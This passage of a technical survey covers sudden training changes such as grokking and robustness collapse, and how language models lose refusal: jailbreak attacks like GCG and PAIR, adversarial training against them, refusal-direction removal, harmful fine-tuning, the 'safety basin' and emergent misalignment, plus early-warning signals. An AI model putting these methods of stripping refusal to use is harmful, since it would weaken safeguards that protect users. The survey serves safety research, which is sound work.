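Later work has limited this argument. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whichever score is used. This shows that some thresholds are real, but the number of layers can change only in whole steps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not all. For example, models trained from different seeds sometimes fall into two distinct groups.

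Grokking shows why the choice of continuous score matters. Test loss and restricted loss are both continuous, but test loss stayed flat for 8,000 epochs and then dropped suddenly, while restricted loss fell throughout those epochs. A developer who replaces accuracy with loss may therefore still miss a gradual change that another measure would reveal.

### Different measures change at different times

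In grokking, a network's internal structure can keep changing after its test accuracy jumps, which suggests that grokking is not a single discontinuous event. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent its inputs. In simple networks trained on modular arithmetic, effective rank was still three to five times its final value when test accuracy jumped, and it kept falling for at least another 10,000 steps.

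A single measurement at the jump can therefore be seriously misleading. Two networks with slightly different limits on weight size had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump, but after much longer training the first was at about 42 and the second at about 12. In transformers, the value at the jump was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, so the size of the error depends on the network's design.

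The delay also depends on architecture. In one comparison, adding layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals, reduced the share of the compression completed before the jump from 87% to 25%. Some other measures change before accuracy does, and the section on prediction discusses how useful they are as warnings.

Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measured how far a disturbance in one gradient spreads to others and how this spread grows with network size. The exponent describing that growth rose gradually from 0.90 to 1.20 during training, while accuracy jumped. A related peak in how unevenly the weights were distributed came within 10 epochs of the jump across 1,000 seeds.

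The task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so accuracy can change only in steps of 25 percentage points and any change looks abrupt. The main experiment shows a smooth internal change behind a jump in accuracy. It does not show the delayed generalisation that defines grokking, because training and testing used the same four inputs.

### More seeds and larger systems

Training networks from different random seeds is another way to test for discontinuity. If a network had to be in one of two states, final test accuracies near the critical dataset size should form two groups. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above that size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, and many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Intermediate states are therefore possible, although few networks ended in one.

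*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test of whether the change sharpens in larger systems. Physicists use such tests to distinguish a phase transition from a steep but continuous change. Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed and increased the modulus p, which determines how many numbers the network must distinguish. They trained on 13 values of p from 53 to 251, with ten shares of the table as training data and 50 seeds for each combination. A follow-up near the critical share went up to p = 397.

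Instead of accuracy, they measured how far the network's internal representations concentrate in a few directions:

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}\right)$$

If the five largest directions contain half of the variance, m is 0. If they contain 90%, it is 2.2.

As p increased, m rose from low to high over a narrower range of data shares. The curves of a statistic describing the spread across seeds also crossed near the same share for different values of p, about 39% in the first sweep and 42% in the follow-up. In a smooth change, the peak in variation between seeds should stop growing as systems get larger. Here, a formula with unlimited growth fitted the peaks better than one that levels off. The difference in AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, was 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the follow-up, and a difference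 above 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

These results support the term "phase transition" for this task, but they do not show that the change is discontinuous. A quantity jumps in a first-order transition, such as water boiling, while in a continuous transition it changes very steeply at the critical point without a jump. For the largest values of p, the statistic showed hints of a first-order transition, but the results from different seeds formed one group instead of the two expected at such a transition. Bi and colleagues leave the question open. Their comparison rules out only one formula for a smooth change, and the largest p was less than eight times the smallest.

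More importantly for training runs, they measured the final state of each network against the share of data it had received. That final state can change sharply with the share of data even if each network changes slowly during training. The theory by Rubin and colleagues has the same limitation. It predicts a first-order transition as the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network changes, but it describes networks that have finished training. Even for those networks, it includes a mixed phase in which only some neurons have learned the useful feature.

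### Slow relaxation or escape over a barrier

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an account of grokking that needs no phase transition. It compares training loss to energy and the weights to the particles of a physical system. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its particles to settle into their most stable arrangement. On this view, memorisation is the rapid cooling and later generalisation is a slow relaxation towards a more stable state.

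As evidence, the researchers built an optimiser that avoids the rapid cooling. Their 2026 conference abstract reports that it eliminates grokking and finds solutions that generalise despite having large weights. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which generalisation requires small weights, although weight decay could still speed generalisation up. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that changing the size of the weights changes the length of the delay. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), a later paper that builds on the glass account, notes that its entropy analysis does not directly describe the path of training.

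Bi and colleagues argue that their common crossing point fits a phase transition better than a general slowdown. The glass account could also be right, because it concerns how a network changes over time, while their test concerns its final state. A network could relax slowly towards a final state that depends sharply on the amount of data.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead describes a network trapped behind a barrier until random variation between batches carries it across. The expected waiting time τ follows

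$$\ln \tau \propto \frac{B}{\eta}$$

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Taken literally, if the wait is 1,000 steps, doubling the batch size makes it 1,000,000. The derivation uses a simplified linear network, and the paper leaves tests on standard grokking tasks to later work. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also describes an escape, but one that follows a measurable rise in curvature.

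The difference matters for monitoring because a slow relaxation should produce gradual changes before the sudden one, while a purely random escape could happen at any moment. Even a perfect measurement of the network just before such an escape would give only the probability that it will happen.

### How far the comparison with catastrophic overfitting goes

In both grokking and catastrophic overfitting, two solutions fit the training examples about equally well, so the training loss gives little information about which one the network is using. A slower or weaker influence can then determine which solution it uses. Weight decay is the best-supported candidate for this influence in grokking, while the candidates in catastrophic overfitting include easy features and random drift.

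Catastrophic overfitting is not just a product of a pass mark either, because gradient alignment, a continuous quantity, falls just as suddenly.

Grokking and the collapse of robustness are less alike in their early signs. In grokking, the network developed the arithmetic rule over thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. Nobody has found an equally clear hidden build-up before robustness collapses. Curvature is the closest candidate, but it also rises early in training against multi-step attacks, where no collapse follows.

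The direction of optimisation also differs. When weight decay drives grokking, the total loss keeps falling as the network moves to the better solution, but Pan found no comparable improvement on the path from a robust network to a collapsed one. The failures differ too, because a network that has not yet grokked fails on new examples, while a collapsed classifier fails under strong attack even on its training images.

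For the same reasons, a remedy that works in one setting does not reliably work in another. Weight decay limited the late loss of generalisation in Prakash and Martin's digit classifier, but an ordinary penalty on weight size did not prevent catastrophic overfitting in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

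## Abrupt changes in refusal and alignment in language models

A language model can lose a protective property while the developer is still training that property, as image classifiers do in catastrophic overfitting, or later, when someone trains the finished model for another purpose. The later training objective usually has no term that rewards refusal, so a developer has little reason to expect the training signals to show a drop in refusal. Most evidence of abrupt change in language models comes from this later training.

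### Cheaper attacks for training refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes attacks that rephrase the request, attacks that change individual tokens, and continuous attacks, which alter numbers inside the model instead of the text. The best-known token attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), searches for a string of tokens that, added to the end of the request, makes a harmful answer more likely. Text cannot change by small amounts, so GCG has to try hundreds of replacements at each step, which makes the search slow.

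Continuous attacks avoid this search. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack adds a small alteration δ to the embeddings. It takes repeated gradient steps, as PGD does with images, to find a δ within a size limit that makes a chosen harmful answer more probable. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models to make a refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable under this attack. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The other, CAPO, uses a preference loss similar to DPO's.

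Latent adversarial training, or LAT, alters the activations that one layer of the network passes to the next. One set-up in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 500 training steps, with 16 attack steps in each. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, avoid the repeated steps by calculating the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests and subtracting part of it.

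R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, while a ten-step continuous attack needs 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared these methods on classifiers built from language models. The table gives their results for a model with 8 billion weights that judges whether film reviews are positive:

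| Training method | What the training attack alters | Computation per step (trillion operations) | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | Text | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT | Embeddings | 185 | 8% |
| LAT | Activations | 167 | 2% |
| He and colleagues' method | Activations, using a smaller copy of the model | 140 | 15% |

Training with the attacks that need less compute gave better protection here than R2D2, although R2D2 might improve with longer training. On two smaller models, CAT only matched R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a reason why altering embeddings during training protects against text attacks. For a simplified transformer, it derives an upper bound on the harm from text attacks, and this bound falls as the permitted alteration of the embeddings grows.

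CAT protects against some attacks better than others. It reduced GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, but reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, only from 90% to 77.5%. *MixAT* adds some text attacks to continuous training and takes a similar time to run. Developers can also save computation by training against short suffixes. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this protects against much longer suffixes, whose length can grow with the square of the length used in training.

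### No known counterpart of catastrophic overfitting

There seems to be no published case of catastrophic overfitting in a language model during this kind of training, but the published tests could easily have missed one. In the most direct test, Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights using CAPO and a single attack step as large as the maximum permitted alteration. GCG then succeeded on 7.5% of harmful requests, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training and 70% before either kind of training. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning were about one percentage point lower than after ten-step training.

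This is evidence that one-step training can work, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, and the difference between one step and ten was four requests. The researchers reported only the final result, which would not reveal a temporary collapse. CAPO training also lasted only about 360 steps, whereas the image classifiers of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli collapsed after roughly 2,500. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because CAPO trains a small adapter on a finished model and the image classifiers started from random weights.

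The GCG attack uses gradients, so gradient masking could make a model look safer than it is. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this by removing the limit on the size of the continuous attack. Without the limit, this attack broke all the models they tested, so it could still find harmful alterations by following the gradient.

Text may also be less prone to this failure than images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared one-step and multi-step attacks on 1,000 film reviews, found that they altered the embeddings in similar directions, and concluded that the extra steps are redundant. However, it made this comparison only on models trained normally or against multi-step attacks. In image classifiers, the two attacks diverge in networks trained against one-step attacks, often only after thousands of training steps in which they agree.

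For the same reason, a developer cannot safely use the training attack as the reference test. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested using continuous attacks to reduce the compute needed for testing. The reported significance level fits a comparison of only four models. Even a strong correlation among models that have not collapsed would not show that the two losses remain correlated during a collapse.

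He and colleagues did find a point at which a cheaper attack stops working. They computed the training attack on a copy of the model from which they had removed some of the neurons in each layer, keeping those that mattered most to the loss. The attack success rates below are for a film-review classifier with 1.4 billion weights:

| Neurons removed from the copy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
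| GCG success rate after training | 26% | 33% | 89% | 95% |

Without adversarial training, GCG's success rate was 97%, so removing half of the neurons eliminated nearly all the protection. Removing only 25% had the same effect when the neurons were chosen at random. GCG then succeeded 95% of the time, although accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed high. Because these are separate runs, they show how little room there can be to remove neurons without losing the protection, but they don't show a collapse during training.

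### What an ordinary safety test can miss

Adversarial training can also make a model refuse too much. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful training requests, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me", but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". GCG never succeeded against this model in their tests, but 12.5% of politely worded harmful requests did. The model had evidently learned to respond partly to the phrasing, much as in the invented run in the first section.

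The R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions when they were presented in the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal this problem because they usually omit the template. A reference test therefore needs both harmless and harmful requests, in the format that users' messages will have.

The result can also depend on the attack used. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) attacked three versions of Llama 2 7B by removing the "refusal direction" from their activations. This direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. After the attack, the version trained with altered embeddings still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the version trained with latent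 adversarial training 16.9%. The last two figures are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. This may make it easier for an attacker with access to the weights to remove refusal, but the experiment covered only one model.

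### The safety basin

A different approach is to take a finished model and measure how far its weights can move before it stops refusing. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights θ along a random direction and measured

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d}), \qquad \hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

S is the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the model does not refuse. The second formula scales the random direction d separately in each layer i, so α = 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of its own size.

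In all four model families that Peng and colleagues tested, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for small values of α and then rose steeply. They use the term "safety basin" for the connected region around the aligned model in which S stays below a chosen threshold and the model keeps refusing. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions changed more gradually along the same kind of path. At α = −0.25, one model solved a simple sum correctly but also gave instructions for creating a computer virus. It still refused to give them at α = 0.25, so the basin can extend further on one side than on the other.

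The steepness of the edge is uncertain. The researchers divided the range from −0.5 to 0.5 into 20 steps, so they could not see how refusal changed within each step of 0.05. They also had the model always choose its most probable next token, so a small change in probability could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. This can make a gradual change look sudden, especially if the test requests resemble one another.

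An answer counted as a successful attack if it lacked typical refusal phrases. At α = ±0.5 the model wrote gibberish, which is harmless but can still count as a success by this measure. Such miscounting does not explain the whole pattern, because the text stayed fluent up to about α = ±0.4 and a separate safety classifier found a similar basin.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

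$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big], \qquad -0.5 < \alpha < 0.5, \quad S(\alpha) < 100$$

The score averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100%, using three random directions. Taken literally, the formula leaves out every point where all attacks succeed, so a narrow basin can score as high as a wide one if both are equally deep. The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Without its usual system prompt, one version of Mistral-7B had its score fall from 74.1 to 20.8.

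Peng and colleagues suggest that VISAGE can indicate how well a model's safety will survive later training. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score did better, as predicted, but with only two models there was an even chance of getting this order by luck, and neither model was safe after the training.

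### Random directions are not training paths

Peng and colleagues point out that training moves the weights within a very small set of directions, and that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to them. A model could therefore withstand a large random change to its weights but stop refusing after a much smaller change made by training.

To follow real training, they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and placed the checkpoints on the line between the initial and final weights. Each epoch moved the model further out, and it ended outside the basin. The total loss of refusal was certainly large enough to count as a collapse, but they saved only one checkpoint per epoch, too few to tell whether it happened within a twentieth of the run. When they added 100 examples of safe answers to the training data, the attack success rate stayed near zero.

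*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Llama 2's weights can move in directions that training actually takes before the model becomes unsafe. One was the alignment direction, defined as the weights of the aligned model minus those of its unaligned base model. The model stayed safe over a wide range in this direction, but became unsafe after a much smaller move in the direction of harmful training. The paper calls the region where the model stays safe a narrow safety basin.

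Their remedy penalises any part of a weight update that does not lie along the alignment direction:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2$$

ΔW is the update, C⊥ keeps only the part at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests on training data with between 0 and 20% harmful examples, the trained models gave harmful answers to an average of 4.1% of malicious requests with the penalty and 21.5% without it. Accuracy on the intended task was about the same.

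The penalty seems useful, but the explanation for it is less certain. Yang and colleagues stress that the harmful direction is almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, but so is nearly every other direction in a space with billions of dimensions. In their measurements, random directions were within half a degree of a right angle, so this property does not distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones.

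Harmless data can weaken refusal too, though less severely. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary instructions. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in one model and from 3.2% to 9.8% in the other. Examples with large gradients did more damage. These changes matter for safety but are far too small to count as a collapse. The researchers compared the models only before and after training.

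### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and others reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and others then produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter and reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. They linked this transition to a sudden change in the direction of the adapter's weights.

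Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust these findings are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on 6,000 financial questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. They used the risky answers first, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps.

At intervals during training, researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Cutoffs like these can make a gradual change look sudden, an issue also raised in the debate about emergent abilities.

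Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, with a large rise in misaligned answers soon after training on risky advice began. Recovery at first seemed even faster, as five training steps on safe answers (40 examples in total) removed most of the misalignment. The model with the rank-1 adapter then stayed aligned through another phase of training on risky advice.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, which may be part of the reason. A few good examples therefore may not repair a misaligned model, and a repaired model may not resist bad examples afterwards.

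They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's weights. If v_t is an adapter vector at step t, the measure is

$$\cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

A value of −1 means training moved the vector in a straight line, and +1 means it reversed direction. The measure spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the spike did not recur.

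These results weaken the evidence for fast recovery and for a reliable internal sign of the transition, but emergent misalignment itself also appeared in these experiments. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so the sharp transition that Turner and others reported may still occur in other set-ups.

Rao and colleagues also tested the model on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model had started to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful requests had changed little. A developer whose reference test contains only harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment, no matter how often they run the test.

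## Can a collapse be predicted from training signals?

A developer who knew a collapse was coming could save a checkpoint or change the training settings before the property was lost. Several signals change before a collapse, some well before it. But hardly anyone has measured how often the same changes occur in healthy runs, so it is unclear how reliable they are as warnings.

Two numbers describe a warning. The lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the collapse. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the warning also appears. For prediction to work in practice, five things must be true:

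1. Something builds up before the fall.
2. A cheap signal shows it.
3. The signal behaves differently in healthy runs.
4. The lead time allows a response.
5. The rule also works on new models and tasks.

### The build-up before a collapse

The clearest warning sign appears before image classifiers lose their robustness. Every 50 batches, Pan compared the direction of the one-step attack used in training with the direction of a PGD attack. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 dropped only after that. The cosine declined in all three seeds. Some images lose their robustness earlier than others, but tracking the most vulnerable ones separately did not give an earlier warning.

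Wang's household agents also changed in stages. Their entropy fell, their predictions became almost perfect, and their attempts lengthened to the 50-step limit. This combination appeared 15 to 30 training steps before their success rate began its final decline.

A build-up is not guaranteed, however, since a purely random escape, as in one account of grokking, would have none.

### Critical slowing down

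Ecologists have a general theory of early warnings, which Marten Scheffer and others brought to wide attention in 2009. A stable system, such as a clear lake, returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. Near a tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken and it recovers more slowly. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. In the simplest model, the system's deviation x from its usual state follows

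$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\, x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here φ is the share of a deviation that remains one time step later, and ε is a random disturbance with variance σ². The correlation between successive values, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ. The variance of x is σ²/(1 − φ²), so both statistics rise as φ approaches 1:

| Autocorrelation φ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x, with σ² = 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 50 |

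The theory is attractive because it can be applied without knowing how the particular system works. Pan found the expected pattern in the angle between the two attacks. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the angle's cosine rose 150- to 280-fold and the cosine's autocorrelation rose from about 0.7 to 0.88, in both seeds he examined.

However, the sizes of these two changes do not fit the simple model. If the disturbances stay the same, a rise in φ from 0.7 to 0.88 only slightly more than doubles the variance, so most of the measured increase must have another cause. One possible cause is the decline of the cosine itself, because any trend adds to the variance. The theory also assumes a restoring force that gradually weakens, but by Pan's account training exerts almost no force against the drift from the start.

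Evidence of this kind is also prone to selection bias. Among 1,000 systems whose stability never changes, 50 might cross some threshold by chance. Just before crossing, those 50 will usually have moved a long way in one direction, which raises their variance and autocorrelation. Someone who studied only those 50 would conclude that these statistics predict the crossing.

In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described this mistake as a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses how often collapsing systems show a pattern with how often systems showing that pattern go on to collapse. To avoid it, researchers need the same measurements from systems that did not collapse. Pan examined two seeds and both collapsed, so that comparison isn't possible with them.

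### Signals of lost robustness

*SORA* proposes a signal called PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment, that needs almost no extra computation:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x'),\; \nabla_x \ell(x'+\delta)\big), \qquad x' = x + \eta$$

Here x is the image, η is the random change first made to it, and δ is the step the training attack then takes. SORA uses the same two gradients to set its step length.

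If the loss is nearly linear around the picture, the two gradients point the same way and PertAlign is close to 1. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the slope changed from 0.8 to −0.8, it would be −1. For a short step of length α, the paper derives

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2$$

where h is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step, relative to the gradient's own size, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. The signal therefore measures the curvature that makes a one-step attack fail.

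In the run that the paper illustrates, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Gradient alignment, the quantity behind the GradAlign remedy, began to drop at the same batch as PertAlign, so PertAlign's advantage in this run was that it needs less compute. Three other measures reacted later, including the share of attacked images with a lower loss than the originals.

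Pan's comparison of attack directions gives an earlier warning but requires a PGD attack. Running a ten-step attack on one ordinary batch in every 50 would add ten gradient computations to the roughly 100 that one-step training performs over those 50 batches.

This measure detected one of the collapses that PGD-10 had missed on validation images, because the cosine had fallen to 0.06. In Pan's other collapsed network with a high validation score, the cosine was still 0.85 at the end of training, so the developer could not have detected that collapse with either measurement.

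Several other signals gave no reliable warning:

- **Statistics computed once per epoch.** Variance and autocorrelation gave a warning in only 3 of the 11 collapses in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 logs. The whole decline in the cosine takes less than an epoch, so it can fit between two readings.
- **The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy.** Gaps of 15 percentage points also occurred in healthy runs.
- **A weak multi-step attack.** Accuracy under PGD-3 rose during the collapse.
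- **Changes in the network's output probabilities.** Pan tried a correction triggered by the KL divergence between output distributions. In one of five runs, robustness declined slowly, the divergence never reached the trigger, and the network ended with 7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Signals in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues identified a rise in average answer length as a warning of collapse in mathematics training. The average rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. This happened near step 110 in a model with 4 billion weights and near step 90 in one with 8 billion. The smaller model collapsed about 190 steps after the rise, around step 300. The connection is plausible because tripling the length raises their upper bound on the gradient error ninefold.

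The learning-rate scheduler described earlier uses the surge to time its cuts to the learning rate. For the larger model, cutting every 160 steps worked best. With an interval of 204 steps, accuracy on competition problems declined.

The number of passes through the data would have been a worse predictor of when the collapse would happen. A run with a quarter of the data collapsed later than the run with all of it, although it had repeated each problem far more often.

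A sudden change in answer length is not a reliable general warning of collapse, since longer answers can also reflect better reasoning. The direction of the change also varies. In one of the mathematics runs described earlier, answers became much shorter as accuracy fell. One of Wang's 8B agents, trained with a separate prediction loss, went from 179 to 36 tokens per step as it collapsed.

The mismatch between text generator and trainer is closer to the suspected cause, but in Zhang and colleagues' main run it rose at about the same time as accuracy collapsed, which left no useful lead time. Dong and colleagues measured the mismatch as the standard deviation, across all tokens in a step, of the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. It also grew, though more slowly, in a run with truncated importance weights that achieved better validation scores, so growth alone does not identify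 a failing run.

KL divergence can miss the problem entirely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tracked two common estimates of it:

$$K_1 = -\ln r, \qquad K_3 = (r-1) - \ln r$$

where r is a token's current probability divided by its old one. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, both estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

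This is because r then compares the trainer only with itself. In the earlier example of a mismatched token, r starts at 1 with recomputed probabilities, so K₁ and K₃ are both zero. With the generator's probability, r is 0.78, K₁ is 0.25 and K₃ is 0.03. Both estimates rose noticeably in runs that used the generator's probabilities. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the gradient norm gave no early warning either, because it spiked only after the reward had begun to decline.

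### False alarms in healthy runs

Wang's warning rule has the best test on both collapsing and healthy runs in reinforcement learning. It raises an alarm once three things have happened, not necessarily at the same time:

- The policy's entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- The average attempt has reached 95% of the permitted length.

Entropy alone would have raised false alarms, because it fell to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding and even lower in the healthy agent described earlier.

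Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to fourteen others. The rule raised an alarm in all three runs that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also raised an alarm in one of the eleven runs that didn't collapse. The agent from that run later scored 38.6% in a larger evaluation, somewhat below the baseline, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

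The rule was based partly on two of the eleven healthy runs, so only nine are independent. It detected three out of three collapses and raised one false alarm in those nine runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 43% (one-sided 95% bounds). Wang never applied the rule to five further collapses that came after the evaluation date.

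Pan's measurements of validation accuracy under the PGD-10 attack provide the most clearly documented separation between healthy and collapsing runs. In 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse he observed, it fell by at least 9.6 points. A threshold of 8 points separates the two, although Pan chose it after seeing these figures. The threshold detects a collapse only after it has begun, so it gives no advance warning.

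Researchers have also built detectors for grokking, where the event is an improvement. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples. They fitted a simple linear model of how the distribution of these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training, and took a poor fit as the warning. They tested several alarm thresholds on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not:

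| Alarm when the error exceeds | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its baseline | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times its baseline | 40% | 25% | – |

The detector scored a randomly chosen grokking run higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. But every fixed threshold either missed many grokking runs or raised many false alarms. At the middle threshold, which the researchers had selected, only four of the ten alarms were correct.

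Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured whether the order of two training batches matters:

$$D = \frac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta\, g_A\|\;\|\eta\, g_B\|}$$

Here θ_AB are the weights after a step on batch A and then one on batch B, θ_BA are the weights after the same steps in reverse order, g_A and g_B are the gradients, and η is the step size. On a flat or evenly sloping loss, the order makes no difference, so D is zero. Xu defined the warning as the first time D exceeded both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. Among the runs that grokked, the warning came before grokking in 11 of 12 on a task of translating commands into actions, and in nearly all on a task with nested brackets.

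Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps, so the warning is a poor guide to when the change will come. Xu reports that the lead time follows a power law in the grokking step. Much of that relationship is automatic, because the lead time is the grokking step minus the warning step, and the warning usually came so early that subtracting it made little difference. In Xu's earlier work, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, which suggests that a tenfold threshold could often raise false alarms.

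A third detector separates networks that grok from those that don't, but it does not work on a single run. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Ping Wang, 2026) uses the growth exponent from the earlier XOR study, which describes how cascades of disturbances between gradients grow with network size. The exponent differed between the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before accuracy rose, but computing it requires networks of several sizes. The paper's main sign of the transition is the exponent crossing 1. In the modular-addition networks, this crossing appeared only after the networks were aligned by the time each one grokked, which isn't known during training.

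### A benchmark with equal false-alarm rates

A detector can look better than others simply because it raises more alarms. To control for this, *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, June 2026) accepted a detector only if it raised false alarms in 3 to 7% of healthy cases. The main tests used stock-market data from the crashes of 2018 and 2020 and simulated film recommendations for 40,339 users, so they bear on AI training only by analogy. Mullett left an equivalent test on language models for later.

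No detector met the requirement on either dataset. On the market data, a detector based on autocorrelation, one of the classic signs of critical slowing down, raised alarms in 5 of 38 calm periods and 1 of 16 crash periods. Another, based on how irregular the data were, raised alarms in 14 calm periods and 4 crash periods. Both raised alarms at a higher rate in calm periods than in crash periods. Mullett's own detector raised no alarms.

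The requirement is strict, especially on the market data, where a detector falls within the band only if it raises false alarms in exactly 2 of the 38 calm periods. A detector that fails the requirement can still be informative. On the film data, one detector raised alarms in 1.4% of healthy cases and 11.1% of the others, although it missed most of the latter.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Event | Lead time | Extra computation | Runs tested | False alarms |
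|---|---|---|---|---|---|
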